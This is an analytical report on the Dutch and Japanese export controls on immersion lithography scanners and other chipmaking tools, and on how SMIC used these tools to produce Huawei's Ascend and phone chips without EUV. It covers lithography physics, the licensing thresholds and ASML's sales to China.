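# Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools and the making of Huawei's Ascend chips

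## Lithography and the limits on China before 2023

Since 2023 the Netherlands and Japan have required companies to get a licence before exporting certain advanced chipmaking machines. The most important of these machines are immersion lithography scanners, which print the circuit patterns of advanced chips. Two companies, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan, supply nearly all of them. The United States had asked both governments for the controls as part of its effort to keep China from making its own advanced chips. Those chips include the Ascend processors, which the Chinese technology company Huawei designs for training and running AI models. The Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC made the early generations of Ascend, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China, is the main producer of the later ones.

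### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers built on a silicon disc called a wafer. To make each layer, the chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, the resist, and loads it into a lithography scanner, which ASML's *Lithography principles* describes as essentially a projection system. The scanner shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the wafer. It then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. Afterwards a developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the material underneath.

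The Rayleigh criterion gives the finest detail that a scanner can print in one exposure:

R = k1 × wavelength / NA

R is the width of the smallest feature. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the quality of the resist and the mask. Engineers have lowered k1 over the years, but ASML puts its physical limit at 0.25, the value the Dutch and Japanese rules later used to define a scanner's resolution. Production runs a little above that limit. *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography in vogelvlucht*, a 2007 article in the Dutch engineering journal Mikroniek, gave 0.28 as the practical floor at the time. Any large gain in resolution therefore has to come from a shorter wavelength or a higher NA.

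By the early 2000s chipmakers were using 193 nm light, in the deep ultraviolet (DUV), and planned to move to 157 nm. According to Hofman (2023), *How immersion lithography saved Moore’s Law*, a history on ASML's website, the plan failed because the new wavelength needed calcium fluoride lenses, whose double refraction was far greater than the image could tolerate. At an industry conference in December 2001, engineers discussed keeping the old wavelength and putting a layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer.

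Water allows a higher NA because NA equals n × sin(φ/2), where n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer, and φ is the opening angle of the cone of light. Air has an index of 1.00 and a sine never exceeds 1, so a dry scanner cannot have an NA above 1. The highest NA of ASML's dry scanners was 0.93. Water has an index of 1.44, according to Nikon's *Immersion lithography technology supports leading-edge semiconductor production*. ASML's first immersion scanner for volume production raised the NA to 1.2 in 2006. Its successor, which began shipping in July 2007, reached 1.35 (ASML, 2007).

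With k1 at its limit of 0.25, the formula gives these best cases:

| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| Immersion DUV, 2006 | 193 nm | 1.20 | 40 nm |
| Immersion DUV, from 2007 | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| EUV, newest optics | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Resolution in practice is slightly coarser. Nikon gives 38 nm for immersion, and Tom's Hardware's 2026 survey, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, gives 13 nm for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners with an NA of 0.33. The wavelength of EUV light is about a fourteenth of 193 nm, which more than makes up for the lower NA. But most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains.

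The numerical aperture (NA) of immersion scanners has not increased since 2007. The NXT:2100i, a recent ASML model, still has an NA of 1.35. Newer models mainly work faster and place patterns more accurately, which determines how far below a scanner's nominal resolution a chipmaker can print.

### Multiple patterning

Engineers describe dense patterns by their pitch, the combined width of one line and one gap. Lines of 38 nm with equal gaps have a pitch of 76 nm. Advanced chips need much smaller pitches. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* gives pitches of 18 to 28 nm for the fins (the silicon ridges that form the transistors) and 24 to 32 nm for the metal wiring in chips of the 7 nm and 5 nm process nodes. TSMC's first 7 nm process had a larger wiring pitch, 40 nm, since "7 nm" is a trade name for a generation of manufacturing and no longer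 a measurement. But 40 nm is still about half the smallest pitch that one immersion exposure can print, so chipmakers use multiple patterning, in which they build up one layer in several steps.

The simplest version is double exposure. Designers split the layer between two masks, each holding every second line, so that each mask is coarse enough for the scanner to print. The fab prints the first mask and etches its lines into a hard film on the wafer. It then strips off the used resist, applies a fresh coat and returns the wafer to the scanner, which prints the second set of lines between the first. A final etch transfers the combined pattern into the layer. Two patterns with a pitch of 80 nm become one with a pitch of 40 nm, if the second is aligned correctly. At that pitch the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, and an alignment error of 3 nm makes the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm.

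Self-aligned double patterning removes this error because the thickness of a film sets the spacing. The scanner prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm. A deposition tool covers them with an even film, and an etch then clears the film from all flat surfaces but leaves it on the mandrels' side walls. When the fab removes the mandrels, two thin walls remain for every printed line, which halves the pitch. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab repeats the cycle, using the first set of walls as mandrels for a second set. This can shrink a pitch of 76 nm to 19 nm with a single exposure.

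The single exposure produces only long parallel lines, however, and a circuit needs lines with breaks in them. The fab makes these breaks with additional masks, and in the densest layers the breaks are too close together to fit on one mask. *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, a paper from the Belgian research institute imec, describes how immersion lithography could pattern the tightest wiring of a 5 nm chip. Quadruple patterning forms the lines, and three more masks, each with its own exposure and etch, create the breaks. The layer therefore needs four exposures, compared with one for direct EUV patterning.

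TSMC has reported a similar ratio. James, writing in the trade journal Semiconductor Digest, describes an image from TSMC's 2019 presentation of its 5 nm process in which one EUV mask replaces five immersion masks. SemiWiki, a trade website, noted that each EUV layer saved more than four immersion layers according to TSMC's paper, but more than three according to the speaker on stage. Tom's Hardware says the 7 nm node takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV and nine with EUV.

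Each additional exposure takes up scanner time. The NXT:2100i, an immersion scanner, exposes 295 wafers an hour, so it can process about 74 wafers an hour when a layer needs four exposures. An EUV scanner of the NXE:3600D type exposes 160 wafers an hour and finishes the layer in one pass. The four exposures therefore take about twice as much scanner time as the single EUV pass, though an immersion scanner is much cheaper. But each exposure also requires its own coating, etching and cleaning, which lengthen production, and each of those steps can ruin some of the chips. If 25 extra steps each ruined 1 percent of the chips on a wafer, 22 percent would be lost.

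That last figure is only an illustration, but chipmakers have reported the effect. TSMC stated in its annual report for 2019 that its 6 nm process, which uses EUV to reduce the number of masks, could achieve better yield (the share of chips that work) and shorter production cycles than its 7 nm process on the same products. This is good evidence, since the products were the same, though it comes from a company advertising its newer process. Shilov (2018), in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*, reported that Intel sometimes had to expose a wafer up to six times to draw one feature, and that it blamed low yields on this heavy use of multiple patterning. Its 10 nm processors, originally due in 2016, slipped to 2019. Yet multiple patterning did work for TSMC, which brought its first 7 nm process into volume production without EUV.

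Chipmaking depends on overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another. When each layer took one exposure, overlay mattered mainly between layers. A misplaced wire touches less of the contact below it, which raises the resistance and slows the chip. With multiple patterning, overlay also matters within a layer. Self-aligned methods still need accurate overlay because the cuts must fall on the right lines. Jos Benschop, a senior ASML executive whom Hofman quotes, says that overlay replaced resolution as "the critical parameter" for making features smaller.

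Raaijmakers, in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*, reports that overlay error fell from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i and 1 nm on the NXT:2050i. Over the same three models, output rose from 175 to 295 wafers an hour. He also describes dedicated chuck overlay, one of the tests behind such figures. The scanner prints 49 marks in one exposure field, prints a second layer of marks over them, and measures how far apart the two sets are. The Dutch rules later used this measure to determine which immersion scanners needed a licence, because scanners from 2007 and 2022 have almost the same resolution.

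### China's position at the end of 2022

China had no EUV scanners. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how American officials tried to stop the sale. They first looked for a way to block it themselves. US rules reached many foreign-made goods only if American components made up more than 25 percent of their value, and a Commerce Department audit found that the EUV machine fell below that threshold, according to one of Reuters' sources. The officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale, and Rutte received a US intelligence report on its possible consequences when he visited the White House in July.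 The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

The Dutch government never explained the decision, but the US ambassador acknowledged in DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) that the United States wanted to discourage such exports. The refusal has held. When the US commerce secretary reportedly voiced concern in 2026 that EUV technology had reached China, ASML categorically denied ever having shipped an EUV system there, according to Liu's *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (2026). ASML did continue to sell immersion scanners to Chinese customers.

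The US government put Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019. In May 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign manufacturers made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. TSMC relied on such equipment and stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei then needed a manufacturer in China for new advanced processors, including Ascend, and SMIC was the most advanced one there.

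SMIC was further along than many had assumed. In July 2022 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that it had found a 7 nm SMIC chip. Manners (2022), in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*, added that the chip had already been on the market for a year. Observers disputed the 7 nm label. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that the pitches were no tighter than those of TSMC's 10 nm process, but that a more compact circuit layout brought the density to 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. He called it a 7 nm "class" process.

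How SMIC made the chip is partly inferred. Abt, in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, a TechInsights commentary, cautions that analysing the finished chip cannot identify the tools used to make it. But SMIC had no EUV scanner, and TSMC had already shown that immersion was enough for this node. Volume was the more important uncertainty, and Abt expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited. The chip was also a Bitcoin miner, which is an undemanding product. TechInsights thought it might be a step towards a true 7 nm process with dense memory cells, which an AI processor needs. Jones expected SMIC to refine the process within a year or so and considered even 5 nm possible without EUV, though at a rapidly rising cost. More immersion scanners would help SMIC both increase volume and refine the process.

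On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. Five days later, limits took effect on the support that "U.S. persons" could give to certain Chinese fabs (Bureau of Industry and Security press release, 2022). These measures were a serious obstacle for SMIC, because American companies are among the leading makers of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.

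No American company makes immersion scanners, though. ASML (2022) told investors on 19 October that, on its first reading, the new restrictions "do not amend the rules governing lithography equipment" that it shipped from the Netherlands. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said this was because ASML was a European company whose machines contained limited US technology (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). The restrictions on US persons applied to ASML's American employees but not its Dutch ones. The US government could have lowered the 25 percent threshold, as it had considered doing in 2019, but that would have imposed American law on an ally's most valuable technology company.

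Under the rules at the time, only the Dutch government could stop ASML from selling immersion scanners to SMIC. If the Dutch had acted alone, Chinese fabs could have turned to Nikon, which was subject to Japanese export rules and advertises its own immersion scanners for nodes below 10 nm. The United States therefore asked both governments to adopt restrictions similar to its own, as the Japanese lawyers Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023) recount in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

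## The Dutch and Japanese rules, 2023 to 2025

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in principle to control shipments of certain chipmaking equipment, according to *Select U.S. and allied semiconductor policies*, a timeline of the controls. The three governments did not publish the text, so outsiders can only infer its content from the rules that followed.

Japan's government denied that it was following Washington's lead. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then minister of economy, trade and industry, presented the draft rules on 31 March 2023. He told reporters that he had exchanged views with the American and Dutch governments, but that Japan was introducing what it considered necessary and that its measures differed from the American ones. His answers appear in CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft by a Japanese organisation that specialises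 in trade controls. The measures did differ at first, but over the next two years the Dutch and Japanese rules came to share a series of numerical limits, some of which also appear in American rules. These shared limits are better evidence of coordination than the reports about the deal.

### The Dutch order of 2023

On 30 June 2023 the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant, published *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), an order on advanced chipmaking equipment that took effect on 1 September. The order requires companies to get a licence from the minister for foreign trade before exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands, and it names no country. Export means taking goods out of the European Union's customs territory, so ASML needs a licence to ship a listed scanner to the United States as well as to China, but not to Germany. The explanatory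 note gives public security as the reason, because advanced chips can contribute to weapons and the government wants to check the end user and the end use beforehand.

A scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence if its minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) is 45 nm or less and its dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) is 1.50 nm or less. The order defines the MRF by the Rayleigh formula, with the factor k1 set at 0.25.

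An immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35 therefore has an MRF of 193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, well under the limit. A dry scanner with an NA of 0.93 has an MRF of 51.9 nm, so it is not restricted. At 193 nm, an MRF of 45 nm corresponds to an NA of 1.07, which no dry scanner can reach and ASML's immersion scanners have exceeded since 2006. The MRF test therefore in effect separates immersion DUV scanners from dry ones.

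Earlier control lists missed these machines because of one constant. Japan's older scanner entry, reprinted in CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）* (2026), has the same limit of 45 nm but multiplies the wavelength by 0.35. That formula gives 50.0 nm for an immersion scanner. Getting below 45 nm would require an NA of 1.50, which is impossible with water, whose refractive index is 1.44.

Modern immersion scanners all have an NA of 1.35, so the order distinguishes between them by DCO rather than MRF. The NXT:2000i, with a DCO of 1.4 nm, just meets the 1.50 nm limit and is controlled, as are its more accurate successors, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i have a DCO above 1.50 nm, so in 2023 ASML could export them without a Dutch licence.

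This line is not a physical limit on which chips a fab can make. In a double-exposed layer with 20 nm gaps, an alignment error of 1.5 nm makes the gaps alternate between 18.5 and 21.5 nm, while an error of 2.4 nm makes them alternate between 17.6 and 22.4 nm. The larger error will ruin more chips, but a fab can choose to accept the loss.

Besides scanners, the order covered three kinds of deposition tools. One lays down the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage, another grows crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium, and the third deposits insulating material in gaps narrower than 25 nm between metal wires. The order also listed EUV pellicles (thin membranes that keep dust off a mask's pattern) and the equipment for making them.

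Besides complete machines, the order requires a licence for specially designed parts and accessories, for software specially designed to develop, produce or use the listed equipment, and for the technology necessary for those purposes. It has no exemption for machines that customers already own, so ASML needs permission to send a specially designed spare part for an NXT:2000i to China even if the scanner arrived there before September 2023. This gave the Dutch government power over servicing, which became the subject of a separate dispute.

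An exporter applies to Dutch customs for a licence, stating the final destination and end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of the intended use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it if the application contained false information or the exporter broke the conditions. The minister can also withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter is not at fault.

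### The revoked licence and the American claim

ASML had licences to keep shipping the newly restricted models to China until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024 it announced that the Dutch government had partially revoked a licence for shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. ASML did not say how many machines were involved.

By then the United States had claimed authority over the two models that the Dutch order left free. In October 2023 the Commerce Department lowered its 25 percent threshold for American content to zero for immersion scanners with a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The change applied only if the buyer would use the scanners to develop or make advanced chips in China. ASML now needed an American licence to sell an NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i for that use, although it built the machines in the Netherlands. It could still sell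 both models to Chinese fabs that made only older kinds of chips.

The American rule exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. The Dutch government used this exemption to take back licensing decisions through *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), an amendment published in the Staatscourant that took effect on 7 September 2024. The amendment extended Dutch controls to scanners with an MRF of 45 nm or less and a DCO above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, the same range that the American rule covered. From then on, ASML applied to the Dutch government for licences to export these models.

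On paper, the Dutch rule was wider than the American one because it applied to every buyer outside the EU, not only to advanced fabs. It also required Dutch licences for specially designed parts, software and technology for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Whether it was stricter in practice depended on how the minister decided licence applications.

| ASML scanner | MRF | DCO | Dutch licence required |
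|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 193 nm, NA 0.93 | 51.9 nm | Not relevant | No |
| NXT:1950i | 35.7 nm | Above 2.40 nm | No |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 35.7 nm | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Since 7 September 2024 |
| NXT:2000i | 35.7 nm | 1.4 nm | Since 1 September 2023 |
| NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i | 35.7 nm | 1.0 nm or less | Since 1 September 2023 |

### The Dutch additions of 2025 and the EU list

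The next amendment, *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), appeared in the Staatscourant in January 2025 and took effect on 1 April. It mostly concerned equipment and software that help a fab get better results from its scanners.

Wafer inspection systems now needed a licence if they could detect defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers at least 300 mm across and used one of four listed technologies, such as a light source with a wavelength below 400 nm. Systems that measure overlay on production wafers to within 0.5 nm also needed one if they were built for integration into the coating and developing equipment or could switch measuring wavelength within 25 milliseconds. Fabs that rely on multiple patterning need these overlay measurements to keep successive patterns aligned.

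The amendment also covered computational lithography software for DUV masks. This software predicts how a pattern will distort between the mask and the wafer, so engineers can adjust the mask in advance. The amendment also added more deposition tools and two kinds of cleaning tools to the control list.

The most far-reaching addition for existing scanners was equipment designed or modified to raise a controlled scanner's output by at least 1 percent, over any time interval. On a machine that exposes 295 wafers an hour, 1 percent is about three wafers, so the rule covers almost any upgrade meant to make a scanner faster. Such upgrades let a fab that is short of scanners expand capacity without buying another machine.

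In November 2025 part of the Dutch list became European law. The European Commission had revised the EU's common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, with effect from 15 November. *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), published in the Staatscourant on 24 November, adjusted the Dutch list to match. The entries for scanners with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less, the three kinds of deposition tools added in 2023 and the EUV pellicles moved to the EU list.

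The move did not change which machines ASML needed a licence for, and Dutch customs converted the existing licences automatically. The Dutch order applies to exports from the Netherlands and not to movements within the EU, so by itself it did not cover a scanner that a company sent to another member state and exported from there. The move closed this gap for the best immersion scanners, which now need an export licence in every member state. The entries for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i and for throughput upgrades remain purely Dutch, so the Netherlands can relax them on its own.

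### Japan's 23 items

Japan's rules came into force before the Dutch ones, on 23 July 2023, and covered many more kinds of equipment. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 23 items to its control list, which Baker McKenzie (2023), an international law firm, sorted by category. The examples show what the items include:

| Category | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove oxides or contaminants from the wafer surface |
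| Deposition | 11 | Tools for films of cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium, insulating films and carbon hard masks |
| Annealing | 1 | Tools that close gaps in metal wiring by heating it |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners and three kinds of equipment for EUV |
| Etching | 3 | Tools that cut deep, narrow shapes or remove silicon-germanium selectively |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools that check EUV masks |

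METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023) sets the exact limits. Three of its four lithography items control products because they are designed for EUV, with no numerical threshold. They are pellicles for EUV masks, equipment for making those pellicles, and equipment for applying, heating or developing EUV resist. The fourth covers scanners with a wavelength of 193 nm or more and an MRF of 45 nm or less, calculated with the Dutch order's factor of 0.25. It had no overlay limit in 2023, so Nikon needed a licence for every immersion scanner it exported, while ASML could still ship the NXT:1980i without a Dutch licence.

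Five of the 23 items serve only EUV lithography: the three above, the mask inspection tools, and tools that deposit the reflective layers of EUV masks. Controlling them hinders a Chinese attempt to develop EUV, but it made no immediate difference to SMIC, which had no EUV scanner. The other 18 include the kinds of tools that an immersion fab uses. One etching entry, for example, covers machines that combine a pulsed high-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated zones.

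The ordinance names no companies, but its categories match the strengths of Japanese industry. Nikon is Japan's only maker of immersion scanners. Tokyo Electron makes coating, developing, deposition and etching tools, Screen specialises in wafer cleaning, Kokusai Electric makes deposition tools, and Lasertec makes the inspection machines for EUV masks.

On deposition tools, Nishimura had grounds for saying that Japan's measures differed from the American ones. CISTEC estimated that one of Japan's 11 deposition items covered at least 95 percent of the equipment in the corresponding American entry of October 2022. The other ten covered equipment outside that entry.

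### How Japan licenses exports

Japan also requires a licence for every destination. For 42 countries and territories, exporters with an approved internal control system can use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments. These are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which states agree on common export control lists, except Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Nishimura said that exporters would need individual licences for about 160 other countries, including China.

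Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* describes an exception: exporters to China can apply for a "specific bulk licence", which covers repeated sales to one customer with whom they have a continuing business relationship. METI can use it to let a company ship to a Chinese fab the ministry considers acceptable without applying separately for each shipment. Otherwise the exporter has to submit the details of each sale, with documents such as the contract, the plant layout and a certificate of end use. Exporting without a licence can bring up to ten years in prison, and companies face fines of up to a billion yen or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher.

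Like the Dutch order, the Japanese rules cover parts, accessories and software for using the listed tools. They also cover technology for designing, making and using the tools. The procedure is stricter for design and manufacturing technology than for the machines. Nakagawa and colleagues note that exporters of this technology can get only the specific bulk licence, even for exports to the United States.

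Japanese law is narrower than American law in two respects. According to Hogan Lovells, it does not control the re-export of a machine from the country that first received it under a licence, although METI can ask the exporter to report such a transfer. It also does not restrict Japanese citizens who live and work abroad, whereas American law restricts US persons.

Nishimura stressed that the rules were not an embargo and that METI could approve exports where it saw no risk of military use. Companies had told the ministry that they expected the rules to have only a limited effect.

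### Later Japanese changes

In April 2023 CISTEC questioned the lack of an overlay (DCO) limit in the draft ordinance. Its comments, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その２―各論）* (2023), asked METI whether one was needed with a view to future international agreement. METI left the entry unchanged at the time but added a limit of 2.4 nm the following year. Its presentation *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) gives the reason as a level playing field with the rules of other countries.

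The change took effect on 8 September 2024, one day after the Dutch amendment. Japan released its least accurate immersion scanners from control, while the Netherlands extended its control to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which brought the two countries to the same limit. METI also widened its control on tools that deposit the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage. It lowered the minimum design temperature for one of the tools' supply vessels from 45°C to 30°C, and the Dutch amendment made the same change. METI had published its figure in July, two months before the Dutch amendment appeared, and the two ministries are unlikely to have chosen such an obscure number independently.

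METI's next revision took effect on 28 May 2025, eight weeks after the Dutch additions, and was again similar to the Dutch rules. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) lists wafer inspection systems with the same 21 nm limit as the Dutch rules, overlay measurement to within 0.5 nm, and computational lithography software for DUV masks. The wafer inspection limits also match those in the American list, which CISTEC (2026) prints for comparison.

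Some of the Japanese additions went further than the Dutch ones. METI listed design software for chips made with multiple patterning, the method SMIC uses in place of EUV. It also added imprint lithography machines with an overlay of 4.0 nm or better. These machines, which Canon sells, press a pattern into the resist like a stamp. METI then made more of the etching tools mentioned above need a licence by lowering the thresholds to valves that switch in under 500 milliseconds and holders with at least ten heated zones.

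Japan's control on scanner upgrades is also broader. It includes the 1 percent throughput test and also covers equipment that would bring an immersion scanner's MRF to 45 nm or less and its overlay to 2.4 nm or less. A kit that made an old, uncontrolled immersion scanner accurate enough to fall under the rules would therefore need a Japanese licence. The Dutch list has no separate entry for such a kit.

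### What the two regimes leave open

Since September 2024 the Netherlands and Japan have controlled essentially the same immersion scanners. Their controls on other equipment still differ, largely because their industries differ. Japan controls etching and annealing tools, which are not on the Dutch list. Neither country controls dry DUV scanners, immersion scanners whose overlay is worse than 2.4 nm, or tools below the technical thresholds. Chinese fabs can use these to make older kinds of chips. An advanced fab can also use dry scanners for a chip's coarser layers and save its immersion scanners for the dense ones.

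The rules require licences for exports but do not ban them, so their effect depends on licensing decisions that governments mostly do not publish. The Dutch orders contain only forecasts of applications. In 2023 the government expected 24 initial applications and then 20 a year, and for the scanners added in 2024 it expected nine and then five. These figures are a poor guide to the number of machines, because one licence can cover several, and they do not show how many applications were refused. The METI documents give no figures for licences granted or refused either. Most of the public information about particular scanner decisions comes from ASML, which disclosed that it held licences for 2023 and that the government had withdrawn part of one.

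## What SMIC and Huawei made with the tools they had, 2023 to 2026

### ASML's sales to China

In January 2023, the month of the three-country deal, ASML expected its sales to China to stay at about €2.2 billion that year, or 14 percent of its total sales, but they nearly tripled. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of sales at 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 and 46 percent in the third, when China became ASML's largest market.

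Part of this was a rush to beat the Dutch rules. In August 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese firms were stockpiling machines before the rules took effect on 1 September. China had imported $626 million of lithography machines from the Netherlands in July, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. But ASML also had old orders to fill. Its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, wrote in the 2023 annual report, quoted on TechPowerUp, that Chinese customers had received "significantly fewer systems than they had ordered" in the previous two years. Other customers changed the timing of their orders in 2023, which let ASML catch up on the Chinese orders.

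*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses figures from ASML and four other toolmakers. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i, which the 2023 Dutch rules did not restrict, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. A backlog does not explain this shift in which machines Chinese fabs chose.

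| Year | ASML's machine sales to China | Share of machine sales | Share of total sales | Share of immersion scanners sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.2 billion | 14% | – | 26% |
| 2023 | €6.4 billion | 29% | – | 45% |
| 2024 | €8.9 billion | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| 2025 | €8.1 billion | 33% | – | – |
| 2026 | – | – | About 20% (forecast) | – |

Published figures often mix shares of ASML's total sales, which include servicing and upgrades, with shares of its machine sales alone. Caixin Global describes its 29 percent for 2023 as a share of revenue, but it is probably a share of machine sales, like the 2024 and 2025 figures in Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. The euro amounts from 2023 on are these shares multiplied by ASML's worldwide machine sales.

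China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2025, more than the "a bit over 25%" the company's chief executive had expected. ASML's DUV business there was stronger than anticipated, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. For 2026 the company expects China to bring in about 20 percent of total sales, according to TrendForce. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company repeated this forecast in October. In January ASML (2026) forecast total sales of €34 to €39 billion for the year, so a 20 percent share would put China at €6.8 to €7.8 billion, compared with €10.2 billion in 2024.

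### The count of 343 scanners

In late September 2026 the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) published a report by former American export-control officials on the scanners these sales had brought to China, according to 台灣大紀元's *報告：中共囤積ASML曝光機 美應全面禁售* (2026). CTS estimates that Chinese chipmakers had about 343 immersion scanners at the start of 2026. Trade press coverage began in October with Shilov's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026). WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) lists 270 NXT:1980i, 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i scanners. The remaining 45 are presumably older models.

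The count covers every immersion scanner delivered since 2012, including those in fabs that make memory or older kinds of chips, so "stockpiled" is a misleading word for this fleet. The count also doesn't show how many scanners still run. *Lithography War*, by an anonymous engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein (2026), puts the number in operation at about 350, which is close to the count but may not be an independent estimate.

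CTS estimates purchases of 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in all. WinFuture does not explain how CTS counted them, and it cautions that ASML's published data cannot confirm the annual figures. They can be roughly checked against worldwide shipments. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and 70 percent of 129 is 90. CTS may have done the same calculation, so the match is weak evidence. For 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* gives a worldwide total of about 130, of which 89 would be 68 percent. The total cost is also plausible, at €65 million per scanner and about two thirds of what Chinese customers spent on ASML machines in those two years.

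If the estimate for 2025 is right, the Dutch licence requirement of September 2024 hardly reduced the number of NXT:1980i scanners going to China. Since the government had expected only a handful of licence applications a year, individual licences must have covered many machines.

### How scanners reach advanced lines

The Dutch government can approve such sales because the NXT:1980i has a legitimate use. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Congress that the same immersion machines can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, though the American controls cover only the 7 nm ones. He added that the Netherlands lets certain Chinese firms buy the NXT:1980i to make older chips. A 7 nm line can use an identical scanner and differs from a 28 nm line mainly in the number of exposures, the masks and the surrounding etching, deposition and measuring equipment.

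A company can therefore move a scanner from one fab to another, or convert the line it is on. It can also put a new scanner on an older line and move the one already there, without breaking a promise about the new machine. SMIC has many sites, and its units in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and South China were among the toolmakers' main customers. The American rule of 2023 applied only to advanced fabs such as SMIC South, which has 7 nm lines.

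A restricted company could also get tools through a sister company that is not restricted. The memory maker CXMT is on an American restricted list, but its sister company CXJD is not, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that CXJD was a customer of all five toolmakers. The committee did not look for illegal conduct, so its report is better evidence that companies could divert scanners than of how many they diverted.

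Scanners from an older line, such as the NXT:1980i, align the repeated exposures of multiple patterning less precisely. WinFuture gives the NXT:1980i's overlay, or alignment error between exposures, as 2.5 nm when a wafer moves between two machines of that type. A fab can reduce the error by sending each wafer back to the same machine for every exposure of a layer, but this makes production harder to schedule.

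### What the fabs made

In 2023 SMIC moved from chips for Bitcoin miners to a much more demanding product, a phone processor. That September TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and found a processor made with SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, called N+2. SMIC also used N+2 to make Ascend dies. In December 2025 TechInsights identified the next process, N+3, in another Huawei phone. It described N+3 as a denser extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology that still fell well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TSMC had been making 5 nm chips since 2020.

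A phone chip is a poor guide to yield on an AI chip. If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of working dies is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

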